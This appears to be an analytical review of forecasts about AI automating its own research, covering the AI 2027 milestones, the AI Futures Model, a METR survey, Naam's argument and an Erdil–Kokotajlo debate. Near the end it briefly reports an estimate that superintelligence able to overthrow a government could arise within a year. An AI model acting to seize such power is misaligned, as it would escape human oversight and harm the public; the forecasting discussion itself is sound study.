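The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which matches the best engineers at coding but is much faster and more numerous. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard across all AI research. The third is a system whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one at a company. The last is a system much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Work that would take humans four years takes four or five months if the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 times along the way.

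Kokotajlo and Lifland are less confident than the medians suggest, with an 80% interval for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters they consulted expected slower progress, with a median of one year between the second and third milestones instead of about four months.

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but research only about five times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of five by multiplying a list of gains, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. An extended list gave a factor of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They chose 25 instead because two survey-based methods gave 24 and 26. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for making every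 researcher as good as the best.

### The surveys behind AI 2027

That 2.5 comes from the eight researchers whose answers Davidson cited. They were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They expected a sixfold gain across all skills from having only the best staff. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how much a shortage of chips would slow faster researchers. They asked six AI safety researchers, who said they would work at about 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power. By extrapolation, researchers with a thirtieth of the computing power would work at 22% of their usual speed. If everyone thought 30 times as fast on the same chips, progress would be only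 about seven times as fast.

Above human level, most of the forecast speedup comes from better research taste. The third milestone is two steps beyond the best human researcher, each as large as the step from median to best, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply 25 by 3.25 twice and get a speedup of about 250 times. In their view, choosing experiments that are ten times as valuable makes progress ten times as fast, even with no more chips. They guess that the best possible taste is at least 1,000 times as good as the best person's. If they are right, a fixed supply of experiments puts no practical limit on the pace. But the 250 figure relies on squaring eight people's guesses about a difference between human colleagues, and those guesses are weak evidence about researchers better than any human.

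### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which includes experiment compute as a separate input, lets the company's supply of chips grow, and makes improvements harder to find as software advances. In this model, once AI has taken over coding, speeding up coding further adds little because experiments are scarce. Further acceleration then depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

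With Lifland's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The difference comes mostly from the group's lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which it based on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone still makes each doubling faster than the last.

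The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. They are higher partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, and because companies could move to kinds of research that need less computing power.

The new model also moved the median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The estimate fell partly because the group had found an error in how the old model interpolated the speed-up between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder.

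Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier again. In December 2025, his settings implied that coding would be automated in about 2029. By November 2026, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would automate the whole research process in 2027. He therefore expects takeoff to start sooner, but this is not evidence that it will be faster.

### The August 2025 pilot survey

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a small survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions.

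The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration lasting two years. Both more physical computing power and better algorithms counted toward this growth. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

METR then asked what the participants would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the gap between the groups therefore seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will become that capable in time. The groups disagreed more about a second case, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration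 was more likely than not in that case, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

Recent evidence makes the unconditional forecasts look low. The near-doubling of the pace in 2024 and Anthropic's more recent doubling would together make Anthropic's pace nearly four times that of 2022–2024. That pace would still have to last two years, and the survey used a different measure and an earlier baseline. The survey had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so it is more useful for showing where they disagree than for its probabilities.

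### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong before self-improvement could sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Companies have kept up the pace of progress by increasing their resources exponentially. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

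Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency (A) growing at a steady rate. If chips and staff together supply only a 1.5-fold increase, AI has to double research productivity every year just to maintain that rate. Agents could then do more of the work each year, and staff could truthfully report large gains, without progress speeding up. Evidence that AI is already very useful to researchers therefore does not refute Naam's argument.

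His estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, and the figures in that model can produce a gap as large as the low end of his range. If the threshold is a 15% gain in total research effort per point and the actual gain is only about 3%, the feedback would have to be five times as strong to reach the threshold.

But these figures describe laboratories where people still do essential work. If the gain after full automation is 8% to 17% a point, as calculated earlier, the gap is less than twofold and might disappear. A measurement of today's feedback is good evidence that acceleration doesn't yet sustain itself, but much weaker evidence about what would happen at a company with a million automated researchers.

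Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. In November, METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. This doesn't contradict Naam, because one doubling can happen without leading to another, but it does make the feedback harder to dismiss. Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

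Feedback too weak to sustain itself could still produce a great deal of progress. In the earlier example with r at 0.83, A rose a thousandfold in a year. Naam himself expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology. His argument is strongest against forecasts of many years' progress in a few months, and it does not rule out a few years' progress in one year.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo's debate

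Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and of data from outside the computer stays roughly fixed, but AI becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient at using them. This might produce ten years of progress in about six months.

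Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. It would require much faster progress than the three years' worth in one year that Davidson and Houlden consider probable. They give a 12% chance of ten years' progress within four months and an 18% chance of ten years' progress within a year. These estimates are close to Erdil's, so a person could accept their whole model and still agree with Erdil.

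Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects full automation soon, probably followed by a large acceleration. Erdil doubts, among other things, that there will be enough outside data. Kokotajlo replies that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once research sped up. This is plausible if better algorithms can solve the problem, as the efficiency of human learning suggests they can. It is less convincing for fields where the missing data must come from slow physical experiments.

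The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither saw a huge difference between 20% and 50%, and both thought either figure was high enough that the world needs a serious plan. Erdil, though sceptical, also has high expectations for ordinary progress. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

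Patel's own view is now closer to Kokotajlo's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

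### Disagreements about the date and about what follows

Any forecast of an explosion by a certain year combines the probability that full automation comes in time with the probability that an explosion follows. A forecast of 20% could reflect a 25% chance of timely automation with an explosion very likely to follow, or an 80% chance of timely automation with an explosion unlikely to follow.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that refers to AI research, he must think it less than 50% likely to happen before 2029. A 20% chance of an explosion by then would imply at least a 40% chance of one if full automation came that early. He and Kokotajlo would then disagree mostly about the date. But if 2040 refers to all work in the economy, Erdil could expect automated AI research much sooner, and they would disagree about what happens after it. His own account of the dispute fits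 the second reading better.

The changes in Kokotajlo's forecast between December 2025 and November 2026 were to the date. Naam's argument, Davidson and Houlden's model, and the AI Futures Project's lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves are about what follows. The superforecasters differed from the experts on both. News that agents can do longer tasks should therefore change forecasts of the date a great deal, but it should have much less effect on estimates of r or σ, which determine what happens afterwards.

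Some of the dispute arises only because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR found that people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development, for growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human involvement. Naam and Kokotajlo agree that AI is already contributing to its own development.

The forecasts below also differ in what they predict. Some cover only software progress, others cover all AI progress, and the AI Futures Project estimates the time between two milestones.

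| Forecast | Date | Assumption about compute | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | No growth in training compute | Software progress 25 times as fast at full automation, rising to 2,000 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Fixed | 57% chance of at least three years' progress in one; 18% chance of at least ten |
| METR survey, experts | August 2025 | Growth counts towards the total | 20% chance of a threefold acceleration for two years before 2029 |
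| METR survey, superforecasters | August 2025 | Growth counts towards the total | 8% chance of the same |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's estimates | December 2025 | Grows | 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding; 60% within three years |
| Naam | September 2026 | Based on data from a period of growth | Rapid progress, but feedback 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself |
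| Erdil | November 2026 | Fixed | 10–20% chance of something like ten years' progress in six months, within three years |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Fixed | Over 50% chance of the same |
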